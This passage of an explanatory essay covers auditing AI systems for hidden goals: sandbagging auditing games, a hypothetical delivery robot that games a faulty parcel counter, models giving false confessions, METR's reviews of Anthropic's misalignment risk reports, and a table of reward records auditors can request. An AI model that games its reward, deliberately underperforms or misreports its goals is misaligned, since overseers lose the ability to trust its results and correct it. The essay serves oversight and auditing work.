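Reward records describe objectives that somebody chose, but a model may also pursue a goal that its developers don't know about. Researchers use auditing games to test how well auditors can find hidden problems. In these games, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team looks for it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the flaw is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

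Whether separate reward records would help such a search depends on where the hidden goal came from. Suppose a fault in the courier's delivery counter makes it count some parcels twice if the robot scans them beside the depot. The robot learns to exploit this, and its recorded return rises from 8 to 10 without any extra deliveries. Violations stay at one per shift, within the budget, and the multiplier doesn't change. The safety cost can't reveal the fault, because the fault is in the task reward.

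The separate records still narrow the search, because they show that the whole gain came from the delivery count, which an auditor can compare with customers' receipts. With a combined reward and a penalty of 2, the score would have risen from 6 to 8. That could mean more recorded deliveries, or the same number with no violations, so the auditor might have concluded that the robot had become safer.

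Suppose the habit came from the navigation network the team started with rather than from a reward. That network had already learned to favor streets with a certain chain of shops, and the detours add no time. No signal rewards or penalizes the habit, so training could leave it in place. If it leads to one extra violation on 10 of 200 shifts, the average rises from 1 to 1.05 violations per shift, which an auditor would probably put down to chance. A log of where each violation happened might show all ten on the same street. If the detours never cause a violation, no cost record will reveal them, and the auditor would have to test the robot or examine the data that trained the original network.

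The second kind of hidden goal is a particular concern with language models, which learn a great deal from text before they receive any reward. An auditor who saw only the reward signals could miss the effect of text like the invented documents about graders in OpenAI's confession research. Asking the model about its goals is unreliable because models can make false confessions. To find goals of this kind, auditors need the training data and the model itself as well as the reward records.

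### What METR could see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the argument on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic supports the claim about misalignment with its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an alignment assessment, and an examination of how it trained the current models. Records of reward signals are most directly relevant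 to the examination of training, from which Anthropic concludes only that training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such a misalignment.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Similar doubts had come up in March, when METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive its alignment assessment was.

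Better reward records would probably not have changed the overall judgment much, since an auditor can judge that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe without knowing how its developers rewarded it. As models become more capable, it gets harder to argue that they are unable to, and auditors have to rely more on evidence about training and safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version omitted. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The overall conclusion seems to have depended less on the omitted examples, since it rested mainly on capabilities. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's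 check.

Withheld evidence mattered more the following month. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, reveal that they depended on redacted material, and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss. With the same access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that redacted information was not important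 to its conclusions except where noted.

Auditors could check reward records that a company keeps private. A company might refuse to publish its weights because rivals could copy them, but let an auditor confirm that the safety budget had not changed since the last version. The budget is probably easier to publish than the weights. A customer can understand a limit of 10% on harmful answers to harmful requests, and the limit gives a rival little help with training.

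### Records an auditor can request

Most of the records that help an auditor don't require a constrained training method:

| Record | Separate cost with a budget | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a violation | Yes | Yes, if the penalty is a term of its own |
| Safety limit | The training budget | Only a limit for testing or release |
| Weight on safety | The multiplier's starting value, cap and update rule | The fixed penalty and the scale of the task reward |
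| Multiplier history | Yes | No, only a log of manual changes to the penalty |
| Cost during training | Yes | Yes, if the program logs the cost before subtracting it |
| Violation log for the finished system | Yes | Yes |
| Independent labels that check the scorer | Yes | Yes |
| List of tests kept out of training | Yes | Yes |

Only the training budget and the multiplier's history require training under a limit. A team with a combined reward can keep the rest if it defines and logs the safety term separately. A team that trained a single reward model on overall preferences would first have to collect safety labels.

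A violation log also needs to include which scorer produced each entry, because a team may replace its scorer between rounds of training, as the Safe RLHF team did. If the team keeps the old scorers, an auditor can run them all on the same answers and measure how much the standard has changed.
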